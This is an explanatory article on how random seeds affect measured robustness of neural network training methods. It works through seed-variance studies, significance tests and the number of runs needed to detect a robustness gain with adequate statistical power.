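# Statistical power and significance tests for comparing the robustness of training methods across random seeds

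## What does it mean to say that one training method is more robust than another?

A neural network is robust if it keeps working on inputs that differ from its training data, such as foggy streets when it was trained on clear ones, pencil sketches when it was trained on photographs, or images altered to fool it. Researchers have proposed many training methods to improve robustness, and the usual evidence for a new one is a table showing that it scores a point or two higher than an older method. The older method is often empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training that minimises average loss on the training data.

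The scores in every such table depend partly on chance. Training involves random choices, which the software generates from a number called the random seed. Changing only the seed produces a different network with a different score. A training method here means the whole procedure apart from the seed: the data, loss, architecture, settings, and rule for choosing which saved checkpoint to keep. Each method therefore has a distribution of robustness scores, and each run, meaning one complete training with one seed, is a draw from that distribution. Papers usually report between three and ten runs.

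### What the seed controls

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) lists three usual sources of randomness: the network's initial weights, the order of the training examples, and data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts each image before it reaches the network. If the network uses dropout, which switches off random units during training, the seed also determines which units are switched off.

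It would be natural to expect each source to add its own share of the variation. Jordan checked by giving each source a separate seed and training small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny labelled photographs, with two seeds fixed and one free, 4,000 runs per condition. After one pass through the training data the expectation held: one free seed gave 25 to 40 per cent less variation than three. After 64 passes it failed completely. Any one source produced as much variation as all three together, and nudging a single weight at the start made two networks disagree in their predictions almost as often as two fresh seeds did. Long training amplifies tiny differences, so a researcher cannot quieten the noise by fixing part of the seed. (Fixing all of it leaves exactly one network, and no information about the others.)

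In fine-tuning, where researchers train an already trained model further on a new task, the seed controls fewer sources of variation. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports runs with every combination of two sets of seeds, one for the weights of the new final layer and one for the data order. The two sources produced similar standard deviations, each only slightly below the overall one. But every run started from the same pre-trained model. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch 25 times to let others study how much results depend on the pre-trained model. Each run took roughly 1,728 chip-hours, and few groups have the computing resources to do this. Strictly, a comparison of fine-tuning methods on one pre-trained checkpoint applies only to that checkpoint.

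The choice of training data also matters, and changing the seed normally doesn't change it. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of variation at a time, with 200 seeds each, on five tasks. Resampling the training data changed the scores most, while varying the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. They measured ordinary test scores, not robustness scores, but their results suggest that seed noise (the variation between runs of one method that differ only in the seed) is only part of the uncertainty about a method.

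### What a robustness score measures

One common score is accuracy on a shifted test set, such as ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the objects photographed in the ImageNet training set. Another is accuracy on corrupted data, meaning test images with added noise or blur. A third is accuracy under attack. An algorithm searches for a small change to each test image that makes the network misclassify it, and the score is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the search.

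Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a network labels correctly and for which a program called a verifier can prove that no small perturbation changes the label. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, define the condition to be proved for an input x and a radius ε: the network must give every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε the same label as x. They count successful proofs alone, which they call certified robustness, and allow the verifier five minutes per input. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy because the verifier may run out of time on an input where the network is robust, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound because an attack may miss a perturbation that changes the label.

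A lucky run also means something different for robustness scores than for ordinary accuracy. On the normal CIFAR-10 test set, Jordan found that fully trained networks that did well on one half of the images did practically no better than average on the other half. The networks were about equally good, and the lucky ones happened to suit the particular images they were tested on. On shifted versions of ImageNet, however, some networks from 1,000 runs of one method were better than others on the shifted distribution itself. Why that happens is unknown.

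### Three claims in one sentence

"More robust" can mean several things. Suppose a researcher trains five networks with a baseline method and five with a new one, then measures each network's accuracy, in per cent, on a shifted test set.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.1 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 1.74 |
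| New method | 62.9 | 64.1 | 61.5 | 66.2 | 60.3 | 63.0 | 2.29 |

The runs are unpaired, so run 1 in the top row has no connection with run 1 in the bottom row. Sellam and colleagues pair runs only when both methods start from the same pre-trained checkpoint, in which case a good checkpoint raises both scores.

"The new method is more robust" might be a claim about two particular networks. If the researcher had trained only one network with each method and happened to get the baseline's 63.0 and the new method's 60.3, the baseline would have come out 2.7 points ahead. With 58.7 and 66.2, the new method would have led by 7.5. Either result would be true of the networks compared, and a large enough test set could confirm it, but it would be weak evidence about the methods. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the "artifact", one trained model, from the "procedure" that made it, and Reimers and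 Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, make the same distinction between a model and a learning approach.

A claim about the procedures has to summarize each distribution, usually by its mean. If L(S) is the score of the run with seed S, a method's mean score is θ = E[L(S)], the average over all the seeds one might have used. The claim is then that δ = θ(new) − θ(baseline) is above zero. The table estimates δ at 2.0 points. Anyone who plans to train with the new method on their own seed needs a claim of this kind. Reimers and Gurevych offer an alternative, also about the procedures, that a random run of one method has a better than even chance of outscoring a random run of the other. They note that it can disagree with the comparison of means when the distributions are skewed.

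People also compare methods by their best or worst runs, for understandable reasons. A company that trains ten networks and ships one cares about the best run, and someone worried about a bad failure cares about the worst. In the table, the new method leads on both, with a best run of 66.2 against 63.0 and a worst run of 60.3 against 58.7. But the best and worst scores depend on the number of runs. If two methods are identical and one gets ten runs while the other gets three, the method with ten runs has a 10 in 13 chance of producing the best one.

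Picking the best run by its test-set score is cherry-picking, so careful researchers pick it by its score on a separate development set. That choice can still be arbitrary. In an example from Reimers and Gurevych, two networks trained with the same method both score 78 per cent on the development set, but one has a true accuracy of 80 per cent and was unlucky, while the other has a true accuracy of 76 per cent and was lucky. Which one is compared with the rival method is arbitrary, and so is the result of the comparison. The problem is worse with shifted data. Across Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet runs, accuracy on the ordinary validation set explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in accuracy on any of the shifted sets, so picking a run by ordinary validation accuracy is close to picking one at random as far as robustness is concerned.

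It seems fair to say that certification proofs for a hand-picked network stay valid whatever the other runs did, but that picking the network undermines any inference from them to new inputs or to the training method. Le and Cao reject the argument that the proofs' validity justifies picking the best seed. They argue that the seed becomes a setting the researcher tunes after the evaluation, and that a large gain from changing it gives little reason to think the network has learned the structure of the problem. They also split their 100 inputs in half to see whether the runs with more proofs on one half had more on the other. This held very reliably for handwritten digits but only weakly for photographs of frost on Mars, and the correlations are rough because there were only ten networks per data set.

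### What varying the seed can support

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, objects even to comparing means when only the seed varies. He considers three uses of seeds safe: choosing a good model on validation data, building an ensemble of networks that vote, and measuring how sensitive a method is to its seed. He considers it risky to fix a single seed for replicability or to compare two architectures by their scores over several seeds. Of 85 language-processing papers he classified, 48 used seeds in one of these risky ways, 24 in each.

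He argues that comparing runs that differ only in the seed suits neither of two possible aims. If the aim is to compare the best model that each architecture can yield, the researcher should search for the best seed as for any other setting, and a spread of random seeds mostly contributes poor models. If the aim is to compare the whole family of models that each architecture can yield, the learning rate and every other setting should vary too, because runs that differ only in the seed are a small, biased sample of that family.

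Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had already taken the opposite view in a footnote: "The random seed is not an hyperparameter." Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim specifies its population. If the settings are part of the training method, then runs with random seeds are a fair sample of that method. They can support the claim that it beats another on average *with these settings*, but not the broader claim that one architecture or loss function beats another however people tune them. A team that searches fifty settings for its own method and copies the baseline's from an old paper could run a thousand seeds and still have an unfair comparison. Bouthillier and colleagues found that repeating the automatic search for settings produced, on average, about as much variance as changing the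 initial weights, which supports Bethard's side.

Still, putting the two risky practices in one category is harsh. One fixed seed gives no information about seed noise, while several seeds at fixed settings support a claim, though a narrower one than the abstract may suggest.

### The vocabulary of a test

The standard deviation across runs is the typical distance of a single run's score from the method's mean. It is 1.74 points for the baseline and 2.29 for the new method. It is a property of the method, so adding runs only makes the estimate of it more precise. The standard error is the typical error of an estimated mean or difference, and it shrinks as runs are added. For a mean of n runs, it is the standard deviation divided by √n, so with five runs it is 0.78 for the baseline and 1.02 for the new method. A "±" in a results table can mean either quantity, and with five runs the standard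 deviation is 2.2 times the standard error of the mean.

The standardised effect is the true difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation across runs. The same 2-point gap is therefore a larger effect when results vary less between runs. The sample estimate here is 2.0 / 2.03, or about 1, where 2.03 is the square root of the average of the two variances.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two methods have the same mean. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), an account of fine-tuning experiments, illustrates this idea by describing the spread from repeating an unchanged recipe with new seeds as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. Researchers conventionally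 call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value depends on every assumption used to calculate it, not just the null hypothesis. One assumption is that nobody chose which results to present after seeing them. A small p-value from the best five of twenty runs may reflect only that choice. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is true.

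The false positive rate is how often a test reports a difference when there is none. A threshold of 0.05 is supposed to keep this rate at 5 per cent, but the actual rate can differ when there are few runs, so Colas and colleagues use separate symbols for the intended and actual rates. Power is how often a test detects a real difference of a given size rather than missing it. It rises with the number of runs and the standardised effect, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent.

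A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range for the true difference, calculated by a procedure whose ranges would contain that difference in 95 per cent of repeated studies. It is a mistake to read the 95 per cent as the chance that the true difference lies in the one interval a paper prints, or to conclude from an interval that includes zero that two methods are equal. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found these mistakes widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

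### One algorithm against itself

The best-known demonstration that changing the seed can make one algorithm look like two comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test, averaged over the whole course of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

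That p-value is hard to interpret, because a t of that size on ten final scores would give a far smaller p, and the averaging over training makes it unclear what the figure refers to. There are also 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate will flag about six of them, so one striking split shows that a false alarm can happen but not how often. The demonstration was still relevant, because five runs or fewer was normal practice. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review used five or fewer. It also reports a false alarm from comparing an algorithm called DDPG with itself, using five fresh runs on each side. Welch's t-test, which tests for a difference in means and allows the two methods to have different variances, returned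 p = 0.031.

Reimers and Gurevych trained 100,000 networks for each of seven text-labelling tasks, all by the same method, and randomly assigned them to two imaginary methods. When they compared one network from each group with a significance test over the test examples, they found a "significant" difference in 11 to 34 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Comparing the best of 50 runs from each group, chosen by development score, reduced this only to between 9 and 29 per cent. The test was working correctly, since many of those pairs of networks probably did differ, but a difference between two networks does not establish a difference between the methods that produced them. When Reimers and Gurevych instead compared the means of 25 runs per group, false positives fell to about 5 per cent, the expected rate.

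Most robustness papers have fewer than 25 runs per group. The invented table has five, the same number as Henderson and colleagues' split, and its two rows could have come from two different methods or from the same one.

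## How much does robustness vary between runs of the same method?

The standard deviations in the invented table, 1.74 and 2.29 points, are realistic for some robustness scores and far too large for others. On large ordinary test sets, image classifiers typically have a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 points between runs. It is usually larger on shifted inputs, sometimes twice as large and sometimes dozens of times as large. Anyone planning a comparison therefore needs an estimate for their own kind of score, because a 1-point gain is ten standard deviations on one benchmark and less than a tenth of one on another.

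### Ordinary accuracy

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 different seeds, each time until its accuracy stopped improving. The mean accuracy was 90.70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points and a range of 90.14 to 91.41. He also trained with 10,000 seeds for only 30 seconds each, which gave a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 89.01 to 90.83. On ImageNet, he fine-tuned three pre-trained networks with 50 seeds each. Their standard deviations were 0.08 to 0.11 points, and the best and worst runs of a network were never more than 0.46 points apart. Picard thinks the ImageNet figures understate the variation, because all 50 runs of a network started from the same pre-trained weights.

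Picard emphasizes the ranges, and notes that his field would treat a gap of 1.82 points on CIFAR-10 as a real improvement. But a range is a poor figure for planning because it grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between best and worst is about 2.3 standard deviations for five runs, 4.5 for 50 and 7.7 for 10,000. Picard's widest gap was 7.9 standard deviations, close to what 10,000 runs should produce, so his extreme seeds were not unusual. He worries most that the whole field is searching across seeds in the same way without noticing, since the major vision conferences receive over 10,000 submissions a year, most of them after long trial and error, and reviewers favour high scores.

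The normal distribution is a fair approximation of how image classifiers' accuracy varies across seeds. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring deep learning performance*, trained each of many models with 100 seeds and tested them on ordinary data. Of 28 distributions of image-classification accuracy, 12 departed detectably from normal, ten of them only mildly. In time-series forecasting, 59 of 94 distributions departed from normal, 37 of them substantially. Bigger image classifiers did not vary less between seeds. In 26 comparisons within a family of models, the smaller model had the lower standard deviation 17 times, which could easily be chance.

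The spread across seeds is much larger on small test sets. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collects figures from medical imaging studies with 16 to 188 test cases. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.002 to 0.024 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. Spreads this large can occur without any shift in the inputs, so a large spread on a small shifted test set does not by itself show that the shift caused it.

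### Why lucky seeds rarely make better networks

Jordan tested Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others and found it mostly wrong for ordinary test data. Across his 60,000 runs of one CIFAR-10 method, each trained for 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best runs exceeded 95 per cent. But the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by just 0.02 points.

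Equally good networks get different scores because each one gets a slightly different set of images wrong. Jordan gives the example of two test images, which 36.2 per cent and 60.7 per cent of the networks classified correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97 per cent, of networks should get both right. The actual figure was 21.83 per cent. Nearly all the other pairs of images behaved the same way, so a network's test score is close to the average of 10,000 independent coin flips, each with its own bias.

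It is then easy to calculate how much variation the coin flips alone would produce. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, and the test set has n images, the variance of the test-set error is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For CIFAR-10 this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, against the observed 0.149. Jordan proves that the leftover variance, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in the networks' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on the distribution that the test images came from. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is only 0.033 points, so about 95 per cent of the variance between runs comes from the finite test set.

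He also shows that this randomness is hard to avoid, because repeated runs tend to be calibrated as a group. Among images that 30 to 40 per cent of the networks label "cat", for example, about 30 to 40 per cent are cats. This calibration forces the networks to disagree about uncertain images. With two classes, it implies that test-set accuracy has a variance of about e/2n, where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test images, even if every network is equally good. With 10 per cent errors and 1,000 test images, the standard deviation would be 0.7 percentage points.

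This makes it pointless to train many networks in the hope of finding a better one, but if a researcher compares two methods with one run each on the CIFAR-10 test set, both results are still subject to the full 0.149 points of variation.

The argument also requires training to be long and stable. After only four passes through the data, observed accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points and true accuracy had one of 0.52, so nearly all the variation was real. Jordan found the same when he fine-tuned a large version of BERT 1,000 times on a small data set of sentence pairs. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and he estimates that true accuracy had one of 2.08. For the smaller BERT, the observed figure was 0.80 and the true one 0.21. Repeating the fine-tuning and keeping the run with the best validation accuracy is therefore sensible for the large model, but for the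 smaller one it mostly overfits the validation set.

### Where the argument weakens

Distribution shift is the other exception, and the important one for robustness. Jordan estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy on five distributions from his 1,000 ImageNet runs of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. It was 0.034 percentage points for the ordinary validation images and 0.071 for ImageNet-V2, a newer collection meant to match them. For three shifted collections, it was several times higher than for the validation images: 0.179 for ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual settings), 0.181 for ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch.

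On these shifted test sets, independent coin flips on each image no longer explain the variation between runs. A run that does unusually well on some sketches tends to do well on new sketches too, so adding test images does not average out this advantage. Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many drawings, shared 14 per cent of their variance across runs. No other pair of test sets shared even 1 per cent, so a network that is good at sketches is hardly more likely than any other to be good at ObjectNet.

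Jordan leaves the cause open in the main text but points in an appendix to a 2024 theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They analysed a simple logistic regression and found that its behaviour on inputs unlike the training data depends more on its initial weights. Applied to ImageNet, this would mean that training on photographs settles how a network handles photographs, while its handling of sketches still depends partly on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many different networks fit the training data equally well, and an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one training produces.

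They found supporting evidence using a different method from Jordan's. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested whether the accuracies varied more than they would if errors were distributed randomly among the networks. The excess variation was significant on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ordinary images (p = 0.203).

Even so, a standard deviation of a quarter of a point is small compared with a 2-point gain, but harsher tests produce larger spreads. D'Amour and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions to the validation images, and used the strongest level of each corruption. The ResNet-50 networks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on clean images, 0.3 on brightened ones, 0.7 with motion blur, 0.8 with altered contrast and 2.4 with pixelation. Papers often report an average over corruptions, which varies less between runs.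 Scores on different corruptions were only weakly correlated, and if they were fully independent, the average over these four corruptions would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

The same team fine-tuned a larger pre-trained model, BiT, 30 times. Its standard deviation was 0.8 points for pixelation, a third of ResNet-50's, but 1.9 points for contrast, more than twice ResNet-50's. The BiT runs also varied how the researchers drew the initial weights of the final layer, so the seed may not account for all of the spread. The spread measured for one model can therefore be a poor estimate of another's on the same test. Changing the training method can also change the spread. In one of Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, removing data augmentation produced 3.5 times as much variance as removing 80 per cent of the training images, although both lowered mean accuracy to 87.5 per cent. Many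 robustness methods work by changing the augmentation, so there is little reason to assume that a new method and its baseline vary equally.

Evidence from medical images is more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect eye disease and tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. Performance varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of new images (287 against 3,712) did not explain the difference. Among ten networks for skin conditions, accuracy varied more on several skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain this for most of those types.

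### One hundred copies of BERT

The largest spreads come from language tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a data set for training models to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. On ordinary MNLI data, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

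They then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On these swapped sentences, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Across all examples where shared words mislead, it ranged from 5 to 55 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

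Those well-known numbers describe the most variable of six categories, a category that McCoy and colleagues singled out after seeing the results. The standard deviation was 4 points or less in each of the other five. If a paper averaged the six categories with equal weight, the most variable one would contribute about 2 points to the standard deviation of the overall score.

Some of the low variation elsewhere is also uninformative, because scores near 0 or 100 per cent have almost no room to vary. Nearly all the networks scored close to 100 per cent where the shortcuts happen to give the right answer. On passive sentences designed to mislead them, they averaged 1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A method that raised accuracy on these passive sentences to 30 per cent might well also make it vary more between runs.

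The runs may even fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues divided the 100 networks into two groups by their success on the misleading word-overlap examples. The groups lay in separate basins of the training loss, which are regions of low loss with a ridge of higher loss between them. A mean of 28 per cent may therefore describe neither group well.

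### Newer speech and language models

The same pattern appears in newer and larger systems than BERT. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a language model with about 2 billion parameters, using six seeds and 460 hours of audiobook recordings. On new audiobook recordings, the six runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on audiobooks did worst.

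Error rates naturally vary more when there are more errors, so Ginjala and colleagues divided each standard deviation by the mean error rate. The result was 1.1 per cent for clean audiobooks, 4.7 per cent for difficult ones and 18.6 per cent for Common Voice, which suggests that the change of setting mattered more than difficulty. The ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served accent groups also varied across seeds, and they could rule out a small test set as the main cause. When they enlarged the set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, the uncertainty from sampling recordings became nine times smaller, but the ratio's standard deviation across seeds barely moved, from 1.273 to 1.219. By Jordan's reasoning, this is the expected result if the networks really differ.

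Scaling up reduced the variation between seeds only somewhat. Across three seeds, results for an 8-billion-parameter version spanned 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. More data had no consistent effect on the gaps between demographic groups. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech multiplied the standard deviation by 1.37, and only a larger, more varied 960-hour set broadly reduced the influence of the seed.

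Other recent measurements agree, but they come from very few runs. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a language model to teach other models and scores it by how well those models do afterwards. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was 1.6 points on familiar kinds of task and 2.6 on unfamiliar ones. Estimates from three runs are very imprecise. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2.6 figure is about 1.4 to 16 points. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions.

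*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) covers probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to judge whether its answer is reliable. The spread of scores over five seeds grew as the test data differed more from the training data. For one probe tested on a different kind of task, the standard deviation was 0.10, where a perfect score is 1. Averaging over three data sets halved it to 0.05. The paper calls this variance low, which seems generous for the single data set.

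The spread between seeds can also be small. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), three variants of an image-recognition system averaged about 85 per cent accuracy on a fixed split of ImageNet-R, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.38 points over three seeds. For networks trained to resist attacks, there seems to be no comparable many-seed study of accuracy under attack. Certified robustness can vary much more, with a standard deviation as high as 28.8 points across ten seeds in Le and Cao's experiments, but that figure is not a safe estimate of the variation under ordinary attacks.

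### What the seed leaves out

All these spreads come from repeating training on a fixed data set, often from a fixed pre-trained model. They leave out variation from the choice of training data, the largest source that Bouthillier and colleagues measured. In those experiments, the order of the training examples contributed about as much variation as the initial weights, and the variances from the individual sources did not add up to the total.

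This is compatible with Jordan's finding that any one source of randomness can produce the full variation, because Jordan varied only things that the seed controls. Bouthillier and colleagues also drew new training sets and tested each network on the examples left out, so the test images changed from run to run. The resulting variance was close to what one would expect from the limited number of test examples alone. Two methods tested on the same images share some of this variation, so not all of it would affect a comparison between them.

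Their more surprising point concerns the average over many runs. Runs that share an arbitrary choice, such as one split of the data or one search for good settings, have correlated scores. If v is the variance of a single run's score and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of a mean over k runs is

v/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρv.

More runs shrink the first term towards zero, but the second approaches ρv. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred runs give about as precise an estimate as two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. When they varied only the initial weights, a hundred runs estimated a method's performance no better than about two runs that varied everything, even on the most favourable of their five tasks. A hundred runs that varied everything except the hyperparameter search did much better, matching between two and a hundred fully independent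 runs depending on the task. These took 21 hours of computing, against 1,070 hours when the search was repeated for each run.

A standard error calculated from seeds alone will therefore be too small for any claim that extends beyond one training set and one group of settings.

### Typical spreads

The table gives standard deviations across runs in percentage points, except where marked "range". Jordan's figures for shifted images exclude noise from the finite test set, so the observed scores would vary somewhat more.

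| Kind of score | Ordinary test data | Shifted or harder inputs | Runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 0.15–0.23 | – | 500–60,000 | Picard; Jordan |
| ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch | 0.12 | 0.18–0.26 | 1,000 | Jordan |
| Single ImageNet-C corruptions at full strength, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 0.3–2.4 | 50 | D'Amour and colleagues |
| HANS categories, BERT | about 0.2, estimated from the range | 0–12 | 100 | McCoy and colleagues |
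| Word error rate, 2-billion-parameter speech model | range 0.04 | range 8.57 | 6 | Ginjala and colleagues |
| Student accuracy after teaching by a language model | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3 | *Sherpa* |

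## How many runs does it take to detect a robustness gain?

Detecting a gain as large as the standard deviation across runs takes about 17 runs per method. Detecting a gain half that size takes more than 60 per method, far more than the usual three to ten. These estimates come from the formula medical statisticians use to decide how many patients a trial needs, which also applies to training runs.

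### The formula

Suppose a researcher trains each of two methods n times, and both methods' scores have a standard deviation of σ across runs. Each method's mean then has a variance of σ²/n. The runs are independent, so the two variances add, and the difference between the means has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

If the methods were equally good, the observed gap would land more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5 per cent of the time, so a test at the 5 per cent level uses that distance as its threshold. If the new method is really better by Δ points, the observed gap varies around Δ instead, and 80 per cent of the time it is above Δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80 per cent power, that point has to sit exactly on the threshold:

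Δ − 0.84 × σ√(2/n) = 1.96 × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n, with symbols in place of the two numbers, gives

n = 2σ²(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / Δ².

Here n is the number of runs per method, α is the significance level, and β is the chance of missing a real gain of Δ points, so 1 − β is the power. Each z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with the probability in the subscript, so z₀.₉₇₅ is 1.96 and z₀.₈ is 0.84. At 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, the squared bracket is 7.85, and the formula becomes n = 15.7(σ/Δ)².

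Detecting small gains takes many runs because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Detecting a gain half as large requires halving the standard error, which takes four times as many runs, and detecting a gain a quarter as large takes sixteen times as many.

Stricter requirements increase the number of runs only moderately. Raising the power to 90 per cent increases the squared bracket to 10.5, which means a third more runs. Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons, so a researcher with five baselines would test each at 1 per cent. At the original power, that raises the bracket to 11.7 and the number of runs by about half.

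If the two methods have different variances, σ² is the average of the two. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, give a version of the formula for groups of different sizes, which is useful when someone has already trained the baseline many times.

Δ should be the smallest gain that would change somebody's choice of method. This is a judgement, and ideally the researcher makes it before seeing any results. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against using the gap observed in a finished experiment to calculate how much power that experiment had. The observed gap contains the same noise as the test result, so the calculation adds no new information.

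### Three worked cases

The invented table from the first section has five runs per method and a σ of about 2.03 points. If 2 points is the smallest gain worth having, each method needs n = 15.7 × (2.03/2)² ≈ 16.2 runs, which rounds up to 17. If the baseline already had 50 runs, the new method would need only about 10, because most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the new method's mean.

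On a harder shift, detecting the same 2-point gain takes many more runs. With σ = 3.3, the formula gives 43 runs per method. A standard deviation that large is realistic. The speech recogniser's six runs differed by up to 8.57 points on volunteers' recordings, so their standard deviation was probably about 3.4.

For ordinary accuracy on a large test set, σ might be 0.2 points. A gain of 0.5 points is then two and a half standard deviations, and the formula gives 2.5 runs per method. That is too few, because the formula treats σ as known. A t-test estimates σ from the same few runs and uses a higher threshold to compensate. The threshold is 2.78 standard errors with three runs per method and approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. An ordinary t-test would need four runs per method here, and Welch's test four or five. When the formula gives a larger number of runs, the correction adds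 only about one more.

The spread can differ greatly even between ordinary test sets. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) calculated it for the 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues trained from scratch, after fine-tuning on different language tasks. The standard deviation was 0.21 points on MNLI, which has 9,815 test examples, and 6.1 points on RTE, a similar task that has only 277 examples and on which fine-tuning is known to be unstable. Detecting a 2-point gain on RTE would take about 146 runs per method. On MNLI, a gain of that size is more than nine standard deviations, so a handful of runs would be enough.

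### What simulated and real runs show

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning studied this question early because their scores vary so much between seeds. Power depends on the standardised effect and the shape of the distributions, so their results also apply to robustness scores.

Colas and colleagues (2019) drew two samples of simulated runs from normal distributions whose means differed by a known amount, applied several tests, and repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of effect size and sample size. The table gives their results for Welch's test at the 5 per cent level. The second column, calculated from the t distribution, gives the smallest difference between the sample means that can be significant, in units of the samples' standard deviation. It assumes that both samples have the same standard deviation; if they don't, the difference must be larger.

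| Runs per method | Smallest significant gap | Power, true gain of 0.5 standard deviations | Power, true gain of 1 | Power, true gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 0.046 | 0.115 | 0.370 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.089 | 0.269 | 0.771 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.186 | 0.553 | 0.988 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.340 | 0.862 | – |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.693 | – | – |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.940 | – | – |

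If a new method is better by one standard deviation, three runs per method give about a one in nine chance of a significant result. Five runs raise the chance to about one in four, and ten raise it to slightly more than one in two. If the gain is half a standard deviation, three runs give a 4.6% chance, which is no higher than the intended false positive rate.

The formula agrees well with the simulations except at the top of the table. It gives 63 runs for half a standard deviation and 16 for one, both consistent with the simulated power. For two standard deviations it gives four, but five runs fall just short of 80 per cent. (The paper's own prose is less reliable than its tables. For half a standard deviation, one passage puts the requirement at a little over 50 runs and another at about 100.)

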